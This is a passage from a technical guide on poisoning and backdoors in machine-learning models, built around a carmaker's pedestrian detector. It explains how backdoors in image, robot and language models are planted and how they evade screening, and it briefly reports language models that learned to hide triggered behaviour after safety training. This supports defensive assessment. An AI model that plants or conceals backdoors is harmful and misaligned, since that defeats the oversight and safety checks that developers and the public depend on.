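The best-known early demonstration is BadNets, from 2017. Tianyu Gu and colleagues at New York University trained a classifier for US street signs that identified ordinary stop signs correctly but mistook those with a special sticker for speed-limit signs. Even after the network was retrained for a different set of signs, the trigger still reduced its accuracy by 25 per cent on average, so anyone who starts from a pretrained model can inherit the attack.

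An ordinary test does not reveal a backdoor because the test images do not contain the trigger. If none of the carmaker's 4,000 distant night pedestrians wears a yellow square, a detector that ignores everyone with the square can miss the same 400 people as a clean detector, a miss rate of 10 per cent. More test images of the same kind would not help. The attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which a poisoned model does what the attacker wants, would expose the backdoor, but testers need to know the trigger to measure it.

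Khan and Abusaqer compared random label changes with a backdoor at equal poisoning rates. They used three simple classifiers and two sets of small greyscale pictures, each with 8,000 training images. The backdoor's trigger was a white square in one corner. These are their results for handwritten digits with 20 per cent of the training data poisoned.

| Classifier | Accuracy, clean training | Accuracy, random label changes | Accuracy, backdoor | Attack success rate |
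|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 90.1% | 83.0% | 89.8% | 98.8% |
| Linear support vector machine | 84.0% | 79.1% | 82.9% | 99.6% |
| Random forest | 94.8% | 94.0% | 94.3% | 100% |

The random forest coped best with wrong labels, yet the backdoor worked every time. Showing that a carmaker's detector tolerates label noise is therefore no evidence that it resists backdoors. Poisoning just 5 per cent of the data produced success rates between 96.7 and 100 per cent across both sets of pictures.

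A white square in a fixed corner is an easy pattern to learn, and poisoning 5 per cent of 8,000 images still provides 400 examples of it. Heavy poisoning can also show up as lower accuracy on clean images. At the 20 per cent poisoning rate, the support vector machine lost 3.3 points of accuracy on clean pictures of clothing.

### The 250-document study

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) presents evidence against an assumption usually made in earlier research on language models, that an attacker controls a percentage of the training data. Under that assumption, the largest models would be the hardest to poison. The researchers, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the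 internal numbers that training adjusts). Each model received about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, so the largest trained on 260 billion tokens, more than 20 times as many as the smallest.

The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. These documents trained the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The team also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of data, and ran every combination three times, for 72 models in all.

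To measure the attack's success, the researchers added the trigger to 300 test prompts and recorded the rise in perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the output is. A rise of 50 means noticeably degraded text. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 in models of every size by the end of training. With 100 documents, the attack failed at every size.

For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training tokens, compared with 0.0035 per cent for the smallest. If the attack's success had depended on that share, an attacker would have needed about 5,400 documents to have the same effect on the largest model.

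Further experiments gave similar results. In one, the team continued training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1 to 5 per cent, and the attack's success still depended on the number of poisoned examples. They also tested fine-tuning, in which developers train a finished model further on a smaller dataset. GPT-3.5 Turbo learned the switch to German in more than 80 per cent of cases after 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

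The number needed depended on the training settings. It rose from 20 to 90 when the team cut each training adjustment to a sixteenth of its original size.

Later training on clean data weakened the backdoors, but how much depended on the stage. During pretraining, the first and largest stage, the switch to German faded slowly. At first the model also reacted to some phrases that resembled the trigger, but clean training quickly corrected this, which would make the remaining backdoor harder to discover by accident. When the poisoning came early in fine-tuning, 100,000 clean examples reduced the success rate almost to zero.

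In GPT-3.5 Turbo, 50 to 100 examples of German questions with English answers also made the attack much less successful. But developers can write such examples only if they know what behaviour to counter. Souly and colleagues also cite earlier work in which backdoors in larger models survived safety training, so the evidence on whether backdoors persist is mixed.

Anthropic acknowledges that the backdoors were simple and the behaviour low-stakes, and that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour. *SilentCall* (2026), a later experiment that planted hidden commands in AI agents that operate software tools, suggests that the number of poisoned examples needed does vary with the behaviour. No backdoor worked with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those made up 49 per cent of the data, and success became common from about 1,000. The number of poisoned examples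 still mattered more than their share of the data, but the number needed was several times larger than 250.

### Does a small count work against a camera?

A carmaker that plans for 5 per cent poisoning expects an attacker to need 50,000 of its million images. If 250 are enough, one person might be able to insert them all. The loss calculation applies to images as well as text, but no experiment here establishes whether an attack on an image model depends on the number of poisoned images or their share of the dataset. The image studies varied the share in a dataset of fixed size, so the number rose with it.

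The closest case to the pedestrian detector comes from Zhang and colleagues, who poisoned models that label road scenes. Their attacker cannot see the victim's model or control its training, but can alter some of the training images and labels. Across six kinds of attack, success rates ranged from 85 to 93 per cent with 5 per cent of the training images poisoned, and from 91 to 98 per cent with 20 per cent poisoned. The dataset, BDD100K, has 10,000 images with pixel labels, so 5 per cent is at most 500 images. Performance on clean images barely changed. In the attack that made the main model label cars as road, its score for overlap with the correct labels was 0.631, against 0.632 without poisoning.

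The success rate here is the share of the victim's pixels that receive the false label. It was 75 per cent when the attack made the model label people as road, compared with 94 per cent for cars and 1 per cent for trains, which were rare in the data. Correctly labelling a quarter of a person's pixels might still be enough to trigger the brakes, so a 75 per cent success rate doesn't mean that the system would miss three people in four.

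The trigger's size is a practical obstacle for the attacker. Zhang and colleagues got good results with a trigger an eighth as wide as the object. If a pedestrian 60 metres away is 10 pixels wide, a sticker of that proportion is about one pixel wide. At 20 metres the same sticker is about four pixels wide, but by then a car travelling at 72 kilometres an hour on a wet road is too close to stop. An attacker could avoid the problem by using a patterned coat instead of a sticker. Text triggers don't have this problem because a phrase is identical every time it appears.

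There is also some evidence that image triggers need more poisoned data. *BackdoorVLM* (2025) tested models that answer questions about pictures. Image triggers that performed poorly with 1 per cent of the data poisoned worked consistently at about 5 per cent.

The carmaker could test whether a backdoor's success depends on the number of poisoned images or their share of the training data by planting a harmless backdoor in isolated copies of its data. It could put 100, 300 or 1,000 triggered images into sets of 100,000, 300,000 and 1,000,000. Until somebody does this, planning for a few hundred poisoned images is safer than planning for a percentage.

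### Backdoors in robots

Robot control models learn from recorded demonstrations to turn camera images and written instructions into movements. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, tried to make these models carry out a complete task of the attacker's choice, such as picking up a cup instead of the bowl named in the instruction. With 1 per cent of the demonstrations poisoned, they succeeded in 78.2 per cent of attempts on average across four models and four groups of simulated tasks. They also hijacked a real robot.

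Their attacker controls both the training and the data, and uses that control to stop the clean examples from interfering with the poisoned ones. Two earlier attacks that mixed poisoned demonstrations into ordinary training had average success rates of only 8 to 18 per cent, depending on the model. For these tasks, someone who supplies a finished model is therefore much more dangerous than someone who can only add a few poisoned demonstrations.

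The earlier attacks also damaged normal performance. On one model, success at ordinary tasks was about 16 points lower than the published figure for clean training, although the test procedures may have differed. A developer might notice a drop that large. With the new method, the average drop was only 3 to 4 points.

Other studies of robot backdoors assume more poisoned data or an easier goal. *State Backdoor* (2026) poisons 10 per cent of the data, which would be ten of the 100 recordings it has for each task, and counts an attack as successful if the trigger makes the robot fail the task in any way. *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (2026) uses 20 per cent for most of its attacks and 2 per cent for two older methods. These studies' success rates are not directly comparable with those of Huang and colleagues, because making a robot drop a bowl is easier than making it deliver a cup.

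### A threat model for the pedestrian detector

A threat model describes who might attack, where and how much data they could insert, and what they know. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* sorts eight types of attack on car vision systems, including poisoning, by whether they enter through the data, the model or the live input. The carmaker's threat model for poisoning might look like this.

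| Who | What they can alter | How much | What they know | Attack to plan for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger on a test route | The scene in front of the camera | 2,000 frames | The route | Backdoor with correct labels |
| Annotator | Labels only | 10,000 images | The labelling instructions | Missing boxes around people with a chosen feature |
| Image supplier | Images and labels | 200,000 images | The purpose of the purchase | Any of the attacks above |
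| Supplier of the pretrained model | The model and its training | Everything before delivery | Common methods for retraining it | Backdoor that survives retraining |
| Engineer, or a thief with an engineer's password | Whatever the account can edit | Up to the whole archive | The detector, its tests and its checks | Any, including matching changes to the test set |

The carmaker should base its estimate of how many images an attacker could poison on how it collects and labels data. At ten frames a second, a poster that stays in view for five seconds appears in 50 frames, so 40 trips along the same road produce 2,000. If 100 annotators share a million training images equally, each can change the labels on 10,000.

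Such numbers can show that an attack is weaker than it sounds. Suppose 2,000 people in the training data carry a yellow bag, and a dishonest annotator wants the detector to ignore them. If the contractor assigns images at random, that annotator sees about 20 of the 2,000. Even if the annotator omits all 20 boxes, the other 1,980 people have boxes, and the best score for a person with a yellow bag is still 0.99.

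The attack becomes practical if one annotator receives every image from a town where a local school uses unusual yellow bags, or if annotators can edit pixels and so create a trigger that nobody else's images contain. Assigning images to annotators at random and making the images read-only are easy ways to protect against both.

The carmaker shouldn't rely on keeping its detector's design secret. Zhang and colleagues chose their triggers using substitute models, and different substitutes led to largely the same choices. An outsider who knows the task and the common types of network may therefore know enough to mount an attack.

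The threat model should also cover false detections. In the road-scene experiments, the most successful attack made cars appear on empty road, and it succeeded 93 per cent of the time at the lowest poisoning rate. A pedestrian detector with a similar backdoor could make a car brake hard on a motorway. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers, points out that errors in perception can spread to planning and action. The analysis should therefore trace the effects of each attack through to the vehicle's actions, including braking.

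Each row of the table should become a statement that a reviewer can dispute, such as "One annotator can change the labels on at most 10,000 training images, cannot alter any pixels and cannot choose which images to label." An assessor can check all three limits against the contractor's software. If the carmaker decides not to plan for an attack, it should record the reason.

### Is poisoning likely in a closed dataset?

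Most evidence of successful poisoning comes from experiments in which researchers attacked their own models. As of 2021, ETSI knew of no compromised data supply chain that had done substantial real-world harm. Souly and colleagues note that they did not demonstrate a complete attack that survives realistic later training. The chatbot that turned offensive is a real-world case, but it learned directly from the public.

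A carmaker that films its own roads and stores the images on its own servers can reasonably argue that it is a poor target. An attacker must gain access to the data, get the poison past several checks, and then wait months for the detector to reach the road. Anthropic makes the related point that attackers of language models have been limited mainly by access to the training data, and less by the number of documents they need.

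An attacker also has easier ways to fool a camera-based detector than poisoning its training data. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* describes printed patterns that make an unpoisoned detector overlook pedestrians. Some labels are certain to be missing, so time spent adding them has a more predictable benefit than time spent looking for an attacker.

Few datasets are really closed, which weakens this argument. The contractor's staff can change the labels on every image, the carmaker may buy 200,000 more images, and its detector may start from somebody else's model. Seddik and Seddik say their theory covers both an insider who corrupts part of the data and outsourced training in which the owner receives only the finished model. Souly and colleagues suggest that attackers could infiltrate the contractors who write fine-tuning data, but add that few researchers have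 studied how practical this is.

Insiders sometimes sabotage AI projects. In 2024 ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, confirmed that it had fired an intern for maliciously interfering with the training of an AI model. The incident shows that a person with ordinary access may have the motive and opportunity to sabotage training, though it is not a confirmed case of data poisoning.

The lack of known attacks is weak evidence that none have happened, because a crash investigator who finds that the detector missed a person in the dark could plausibly blame the darkness and not check for poisoning.

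Nobody can reliably estimate the probability of such an attack, but the carmaker can still decide where to look first. The pretrained model deserves the most effort, because its supplier controlled all of its training. Accounts that can edit both images and labels come next, since a few hundred altered files may be enough and one person could alter them in an afternoon. A stranger with a poster probably deserves the least effort, because they can insert only correctly labelled images.

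## Screening data and trained models for poison

Suppose an attacker has poisoned 100 of the carmaker's million training images. An inspector checks 3,000 images chosen at random and recognises every poisoned one on sight. The chance of finding at least one is only

1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 26 per cent

By the 3/n rule for audits, a 95 per cent chance takes about 30,000 images. At a minute each, that is 500 hours of work, and the inspector should expect to find three of the 100. If inspectors recognise only half of the poisoned images they see, they need 60,000. (The carmaker's figures are illustrative, as before.)

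Screening is for poison that comparing hashes cannot reveal, such as a supplier's doctored images or an annotator's missing boxes.

### Outliers in the model's internal representations

Before a network classifies an image, it turns the image into a list of numbers, called a representation. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, use these lists to search for poison:

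1. Train a network on all the data, including any poison.
2. For each label, collect the representations of all examples with that label and subtract their average.
3. Find the direction in which they vary most.
4. Score each example by the square of its distance from the average in that direction.
5. Delete the examples with the highest scores and train again from scratch.

The method works because the trigger predicts the attacker's label so well that training amplifies it. Adding 250 poisoned images to CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs with 5,000 per class, made a network misclassify about 90 per cent of triggered images. The method often removed all the poison, and the retrained network's error rate on triggered images was within 1 per cent of a clean network's. Searching the raw pixels in the same way did not work.

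The method assumes that poisoned and clean examples are far apart. Suppose a share ε of the examples with one label are poisoned, and the average poisoned representation is a distance Δ from the average clean one. The poison then adds ε(1 − ε)Δ² to the variance along the line between them. To match the natural variance σ² in that direction, the distance has to be

Δ = σ / √(ε(1 − ε))

For poison to determine the direction of greatest variation, the means of the poisoned and clean examples must be about 4.6 standard deviations apart when 5 per cent of the data is poisoned. At 0.01 per cent, the required gap is 100 standard deviations, so that direction is more likely to separate day from night than poisoned from clean. Screening is even harder for a pedestrian detector. If an attacker deletes the bounding boxes around people, those people become part of the "background" class, which already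 varies widely because it includes roads, hedges and sky.

Engineers must also guess the maximum number of poisoned examples, because the method deletes one and a half times that number from every class. Guarding against 500 poisoned images in CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, means deleting 7,500 images, at least 7,000 of them clean.

Attackers can also keep the two groups close together. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested the method on sets of 800 images, 100 of them poisoned. The method flagged 135 images in each set, but in most sets none of the flagged images was poisoned, even though the testers had specified which class to search. Researchers still use the method. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) applies it where several organisations train a model together, and *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) adapts it to models of program code.

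Activation clustering uses the same representations to split the examples under each label into two groups, and treats a small, compact group as suspect. It may wrongly flag clean images of people pushing bicycles, which can also form such a group, and may miss 100 poisoned images among a million. *Checkerboard* (2026) presents an attack that uses correctly labelled poisoned images. These largely overlap with clean images, so they don't form a separate group.

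Rare but genuine data also make poison harder to detect. *RPP* (2026) reports that unbalanced datasets make attacks easier and existing detectors much worse, so that they find less poison and raise more false alarms. The carmaker should therefore measure false alarms on its night images separately. *RPP* also proposes a detector with a mathematical guarantee, designed to handle the imbalance.

### Duplicates, sources and influence

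An attacker who pastes one digital pattern into 100 images leaves 100 nearly identical patches. A program can cut all the images into small pieces and list those that recur in different places. Road signs and mud on the lens will recur too, so a person has to check the list. The search fails if the attacker rotates, fades and rescales the pattern, or prints it on a coat and photographs it in different light.

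Source analysis looks for poison that came from one person or company. Suppose each of 100 annotators labels 10,000 pedestrians and accidentally misses about 2 per cent of them. One annotator also deliberately omits 100 people wearing a yellow square. Across the whole dataset, those 100 omissions are hard to detect, because the expected number of accidental misses is 20,000, with a standard deviation of about 140. In that annotator's own work, the expected number is 200, with a standard deviation of about 14, so a total of 300 stands out.

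Engineers can count an annotator's omissions by training a detector on the other 99 annotators' images and running it on that annotator's images, so that the detector has not learned from the poisoned labels. An attacker with several accounts could spread the omissions across them so that no annotator stands out. Honest annotators also differ by more than chance, which makes a small excess of omissions harder to interpret.

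*Development-time threats*, guidance from the software security foundation OWASP, lists another method, Reject on Negative Impact. Engineers compare a model's performance when trained with and without certain examples, and reject those that lower it. This can catch crude poisoning, but not a backdoor that leaves ordinary test scores unchanged.

Influence tracing starts from the fact that every training example changes the model's weights slightly. If the detector has already made a particular mistake, engineers can estimate how much each training image contributed:

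influence of image i = Σ Δwᵢ · ∇s

Here Δwᵢ is the change that image i made to the weights in one training step, and ∇s is the direction in which the score for the wrong answer rises fastest. The sum covers all the steps that used the image. A large positive sum means the image repeatedly moved the model towards the mistake. After a car fails to brake for somebody in a yellow square, investigators could use these sums to find the poisoned images.

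Before a model is released, developers have no known mistake to trace, so screening tools look for images with unusual influence in general. PoisonSpot, a 2025 tool of this kind, was designed for attacks in which the poisoned images have correct labels. When *Checkerboard* tested it on CIFAR-10 with only 20 poisoned images, PoisonSpot missed most of them and flagged many clean ones. The clean images varied so much in influence that the poisoned ones did not stand out.

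### What a flagged image is worth

Suppose a screen flags 90 per cent of poisoned images and 1 per cent of clean ones. With 100 poisoned images in a million, it flags 90 of them along with about 10,000 clean images, so fewer than one flagged image in 100 is poisoned. The screen is still worth running, because an inspector who reviewed 10,000 random images would expect to see only about one poisoned image.

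Deleting everything that outlier screening flags could remove much of a carmaker's night data. OWASP suggests two thresholds, one for removing extreme outliers and a lower one for investigating milder ones. For a safety-critical detector, somebody should look at the extreme outliers too.

Published detection rates usually come from tests with much heavier poisoning. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) calls a rate of 1 per cent "extremely low", but that is 100 times the rate in the carmaker's example. A poisoning percentage can also refer to either the whole dataset or one class. In CIFAR-10, 500 poisoned images are 1 per cent of the dataset but 10 per cent of a class. *SCR* (2026), which tested a new detector on twelve attacks, reports both figures for attacks in which the poisoned images are correctly labelled. It also compared its detector with an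 older one, SPECTRE, assuming that SPECTRE's user would know the attacked class and the number of poisoned images, neither of which a carmaker would know.

### Weight analysis and trigger inversion

For a pretrained model, the carmaker usually has no training data to screen and must examine the model itself. Weight analysis does this without running the model. Analysts collect many clean models and many with planted backdoors, then calculate statistics for each layer, such as the largest weight, the average and the overall magnitude. They train a classifier on these statistics to distinguish clean models from backdoored ones. An attacker can reorder a network's neurons without changing its behaviour, so the statistics must not depend on the order of the neurons.

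The method assumes that the suspect model resembles the reference collection and that the backdoor changed the weights by more than models usually vary. The second assumption can fail when a large network is trained for a simple task, because the network has spare capacity and the backdoor can be spread across many weights in small changes. If the supplier adapted a public model, analysts can subtract the original weights and study only the changes. This makes the search easier but also subtracts any backdoor that was already in the original.

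Trigger inversion runs the model and works backwards from the behaviour an attacker might want. For the pedestrian detector, the program looks for the smallest pattern that makes people disappear:

minimise Σ L(f((1 − m)x + mt), "no pedestrian") + λ|m|

Here x is a clean image of a pedestrian, t is the pattern and m is a mask that determines which pixels the pattern replaces. L measures how far the output of the detector f is from "no pedestrian", and the sum runs over many images. The last term penalises large masks, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The program adjusts m and t gradually, much as training adjusts weights. If a pattern covering a twentieth of a person hides the person from this detector, while clean detectors are fooled only by one covering a third, the engineers have reason to investigate.

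A recovered trigger is more useful than a suspicious score because engineers can print the pattern, measure its attack success rate and search the training images for it. But trigger recovery assumes a small, fixed pattern. It may fail if the trigger is an ordinary object, a faint change across the whole image or a sticker that works only on red cars. It can also raise false alarms, because small patterns can fool clean networks too. Triggers in text are harder to search for because a program cannot gradually turn one word into another.

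### How the TrojAI programme tested detectors

The largest trial of these methods was TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. It began in 2020 and focused on inspecting finished models. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), uses "trojan" to mean a backdoor.

The organisers trained 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. The models ranged from tiny networks to language models with up to 9 billion parameters, and their tasks included classifying images, detecting objects, finding malware and playing simple games. In each round, research teams received some labelled models to develop their detectors. They then submitted their software to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which ran it offline on hidden models, so the teams could not inspect the test models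 by hand or adjust their software for each one.

Teams could resubmit about every 12 hours, so they might still have tuned their detectors to the hidden test set. In many rounds the organisers held back another set of models to check for this. They also made later rounds harder by releasing fewer examples, sometimes only one clean model and one poisoned.

Reese and colleagues give these results for one team's weight analysis:

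| Task | AUC | Cross-entropy | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware detection I | 0.99 | 0.15 | 10 minutes |
| Object detection | 0.75 | 0.64 | 34 hours |
| Reinforcement learning I | 0.99 | 0.09 | 10 minutes |
| Natural language processing | 0.95 | 0.09 | 50 minutes |
| Reinforcement learning II | 0.95 | 0.23 | 17 minutes |
| Malware detection II | 0.99 | 0.11 | 12 minutes |
| Malware detection III | 0.72 | 0.97 | 9 minutes |

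AUC is the chance that a detector gives a random poisoned model a higher suspicion score than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5. Cross-entropy penalises confident mistakes, and lower is better. A detector that gave every model a 50 per cent chance of being poisoned would score 0.69, so the object detection result is only slightly better than that and the last malware result is worse.

Object detection is the task closest to the carmaker's. AUC does not give a miss rate, but one can be estimated if the scores of clean and poisoned models follow bell curves of equal width. If the threshold is set to wrongly flag 5 per cent of clean models, a poison detector with an AUC of 0.75 would miss about 76 per cent of poisoned ones, and one with an AUC of 0.99 would miss about 5 per cent.

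According to the final report, techniques for images often failed on language, and teams had to do significant work to adapt them. Results could also vary within one domain. While preparing a round on Android malware, the organisers found that the best existing detector had an AUC of 0.87 overall but only 0.62 against one way of choosing triggers. Weight analysis worked best on small models with a good reference collection. Trigger inversion needed more computation but was arguably the most successful approach as the models grew.

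False alarms were a serious problem throughout. A badly trained model can consistently misclassify one kind of input, which looks much like a backdoor. Networks can also acquire weaknesses that nobody planted, which Reese and colleagues call natural trojans. For example, if most photographs of cows show grass, a network may rely on the grass to recognize cows. An attacker can exploit such a shortcut in the same way as a planted backdoor.

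The carmaker should fix such a weakness whether or not poisoning caused it, because a detector that fails to detect people beside yellow signs is dangerous. But it should not report every such weakness as sabotage. Running the same search on detectors trained on trusted data would show how often the weakness appears without poisoning.

### Detectors since TrojAI

Reese and colleagues describe large language models as a security crisis and say traditional detection methods are obsolete for them. Later results are more encouraging, at least for simple backdoors. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that tries to make a language model reproduce poisoned text from its training, then looks for recurring phrases that might be triggers. For backdoors with a fixed output, it identified 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no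 false alarms on 13 clean ones. With so few clean models tested, the true false alarm rate could be as high as 21 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

The scanner depends on the model repeating its poisoned data. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this on a model whose trigger was an obsessive tone about a fictional franchise, such as Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt was related to the backdoor. A search for repeated phrases may therefore miss triggers that depend on meaning or tone.

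In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) searched for backdoor triggers using only a model's weights. The method identified part of the exact trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small language models. When Khilar trained models to evade the method, the trigger no longer ranked first overall. It still ranked first in at least one part of each of the eight evasive models, but an analyst would not know which part to trust.

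*TokenScanner* (2026), which examines small add-ons for image generators, is a good example of measuring false alarms. For each kind of attack, it tested 120 clean add-ons made with the same settings as the poisoned ones, using thresholds fixed beforehand. It raised no false alarms, which supports a rate below 2.5 per cent for each kind.

Some tools instead inspect each input while the model is in use. *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026) describes a tool that, in its main tests on one model, detected every triggered input and wrongly flagged 2 to 5 per cent of clean ones. At ten frames a second, a 4 per cent rate would mean a false alarm every two and a half seconds on average. In those tests, half of the training data was poisoned. With 1 per cent poisoned, the tool still detected 97 per cent of triggered inputs. With 0.1 per cent poisoned,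 the attacks failed.

### Certified defence by partition and vote

Every detector described so far depends on what the poison looks like. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) says the most popular way to get a provable guarantee instead is a vote among models trained on different parts or samples of the data. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) use a hash-like function of each image to assign it to one of, say, 250 parts. They train a separate model on each part and take the models' most common answer.

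Suppose 180 models answer "pedestrian", 50 answer "background" and 20 answer "cyclist". An attacker who inserts one image affects one part, and so changes at most one vote. Moving a vote from "pedestrian" to "background" narrows the gap by two. The number of insertions that cannot change the result is

⌊(n₁ − n₂ − d)/2⌋

where n₁ and n₂ are the two highest vote counts, d is 1 if a draw would go to the runner-up and 0 otherwise, and the brackets mean rounding down. With 180 votes against 50, the answer is 65, or 64 if the runner-up wins draws. After 64 switches the vote is still 116 to 114. An altered image counts as both a deletion and an insertion and may affect two parts, so the same vote withstands 32 altered images.

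This guarantee holds for any trigger, including one that nobody has thought of. But it covers one prediction at a time, and it requires the 250 models to be fully separate, because a backdoor in a shared pretrained model can change every vote. A pedestrian detector would also need a rule for deciding when boxes from different models mark the same person.

The main drawback is lower accuracy, because each model learns from so little data. On CIFAR-10, dividing 50,000 images into 250 parts leaves 200 for each model. The combined vote was right for only 55.65 per cent of test images, and at least half of the images were certified to stay correct after five insertions. With 50 parts, accuracy rose to 70.16 per cent, and at least half of the images were certified against nine insertions. Using more parts can therefore reduce protection, because weaker models disagree more.

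The method does much better if an attacker can change only labels. Every model can then learn general features from all the images and use labels only from its own part. With 250 parts, accuracy was 90.33 per cent and the median guarantee covered 124 changed labels. This suits the threat from an annotator who can change labels but not images. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) improved the guarantee by calculating how many changed labels each model can withstand, instead of assuming that one is enough to change its vote. In one case, 10 parts under the new calculation withstood 26.5 per cent more changed labels than 1,000 parts did under the older one. The paper's main results are for idealised, infinitely wide networks.

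Voting among models can reduce accuracy even with a large dataset. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) used 1.28 million small ImageNet pictures. A single model was right 52.5 per cent of the time, but a vote of 16 models was right only 18.3 per cent of the time. Narrower networks cut total training time from 5.3 hours to 2.9. Classifying 50,000 pictures still took six to eight times as long, which matters in a car that must decide within a fraction of a second.

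A better voting rule helps a little. *Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) holds a second round between the two leading answers, which raised certified accuracy by up to 3 or 4 per cent for the basic methods. A more fundamental limit is the amount of data. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that the number of poisoned examples any defence can tolerate is roughly the size of the dataset divided by the number of examples needed to learn the task. If the carmaker's detector needs 100,000 images to meet its 12 per cent limit, a million images can be split into only ten parts, and even a unanimous vote withstands only five inserted images.

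Voting can still weaken an attack that exceeds the guarantee. In Wang and Feizi's experiment, an attack using 32 poisoned pictures succeeded 70 per cent of the time against a single model and 23 per cent of the time against 16 models. But with 384 poisoned pictures, both rates were above 97 per cent. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) reports a larger proportional reduction in one test of a language model, where an ensemble of 20 reduced attack success from 35.7 to 1.5 per cent.

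The single-model result also matters to the carmaker. The trigger was a large square, but 32 pictures are only 0.0025 per cent of the dataset. Wang and Feizi also attribute much of the benefit of voting to attacks becoming weaker when the training set shrinks and the poisoned share stays the same. Both findings strengthen the case for planning around the number of poisoned images rather than their share of the dataset. The earlier evidence for doing so came mainly from language models.

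A carmaker that cannot use 250 models in its product could train a few, each on a separate part of the training data, and use them for screening. OWASP suggests treating a model that disagrees with the others as a possible sign of poison. If the engineers put all of one supplier's images in the same part, that supplier can corrupt only one model, however many images it alters.

### Removing a backdoor

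When engineers find poisoned images, the safest remedy is to trace the source, remove or replace everything that came from it, including images that look harmless, and retrain the model from scratch. Deleting only the images that a screen finds can leave enough for an attack to work. If it finds 90 per cent of 500 poisoned images, 50 remain, which is more than the 32 that were enough on ImageNet.

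A buyer without the training data has to repair the model. Engineers can remove neurons that ordinary images rarely use, or train the model further on trusted data. OWASP also describes selective amnesia, which trains the model on clean images with random labels to erase both its task and the backdoor. Training with correct labels then restores the task. This may need only 0.1 per cent as much data as the original training, but the carmaker would have to check that its detector recognised distant people at night as well as before.

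OWASP also suggests blurring or compressing untrusted training images to destroy any triggers. This is risky for a pedestrian detector because JPEG compression can erase a distant hand as easily as a sticker used as a trigger. It also doesn't protect against an attacker who edits the images after they have been processed.

TrojAI scored repairs by a measure called fidelity:

fidelity = (A₀ − A₁)/A₀ × P₁/P₀

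A₀ and A₁ are the attack success rates before and after the repair, and P₀ and P₁ are the model's ordinary performance before and after it. If a repair reduces attack success from 100 to 20 per cent and accuracy from 90 to 85.5 per cent, fidelity is 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76. A perfect repair scores 1. In the published results of a late 2024 round on language models, the best of seven entries scored 0.52.

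TrojAI's organisers could calculate this score because they had planted the triggers, but the carmaker cannot measure A₁ for a trigger it has never seen. Reese and colleagues conclude that removing a backdoor completely without damaging normal performance remains an unsolved problem, and that defenders cannot be certain a repaired model is clean. They also cite experiments in which training meant to remove unsafe behaviour sometimes taught language models to recognise their triggers better, which hid the behaviour. For a safety-critical system, replacing a suspect pretrained model is usually easier to justify than repairing it.

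### What a standard can ask for

OWASP notes that the ISO/IEC 5259 standards on data quality do not mention ways to detect malicious changes. A standard could fill that gap without prescribing a single detector. It could require developers to record each screening method, its version and thresholds, the attacks it is meant to find and its assumptions about them. They should also record what they did with everything it flagged.

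It can also require miss and false alarm rates, measured on the kind of data and model the developer uses. An assessor needs these rates at the threshold the developer will use, which an AUC alone does not give. The report should state the number of trials, so that readers don't mistake zero false alarms in 13 models for a false alarm rate of zero.

These rates have to be measured using planted poison. A separate team at the carmaker could train 60 detectors with harmless backdoors and 60 without, using isolated copies of the data, and give them to the screening team in random order. If the screen finds all 60 backdoors, the miss rate is below 5 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, but only for backdoors like those planted. The team should therefore vary the triggers, include attacks with correct labels and use as few as 100 poisoned images. It should first confirm that each backdoor works,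 as Khan and Abusaqer did by adding the trigger to a second copy of their test images.

If training 120 full-size detectors costs too much, the carmaker could use smaller ones, but it should repeat at least a few trials at full size because TrojAI found that weight analysis became less accurate as models grew. It should also let some of the planters study the screening method before they choose their triggers, since Khilar's results show how much difference that can make.

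No current method can show that an ordinary detector, trained on a million images from many sources, contains no backdoor. A safety case can make a narrower claim, for example that the screen found 58 of 60 planted backdoors of stated kinds, raised one false alarm on 60 clean detectors and found no backdoor in the model to be released. An assessor should reject the claim that the model is free of poison, even if every supporting test was done well.

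## Protecting the test data and judging the evidence as a whole

Most of the figures in the carmaker's safety case come from running a detector on its 50,000 test images. If those images or their labels have the same fault as the training data, many of the figures can be wrong in the same direction. (The carmaker's figures are illustrative, as before.)

### Faults that both datasets share

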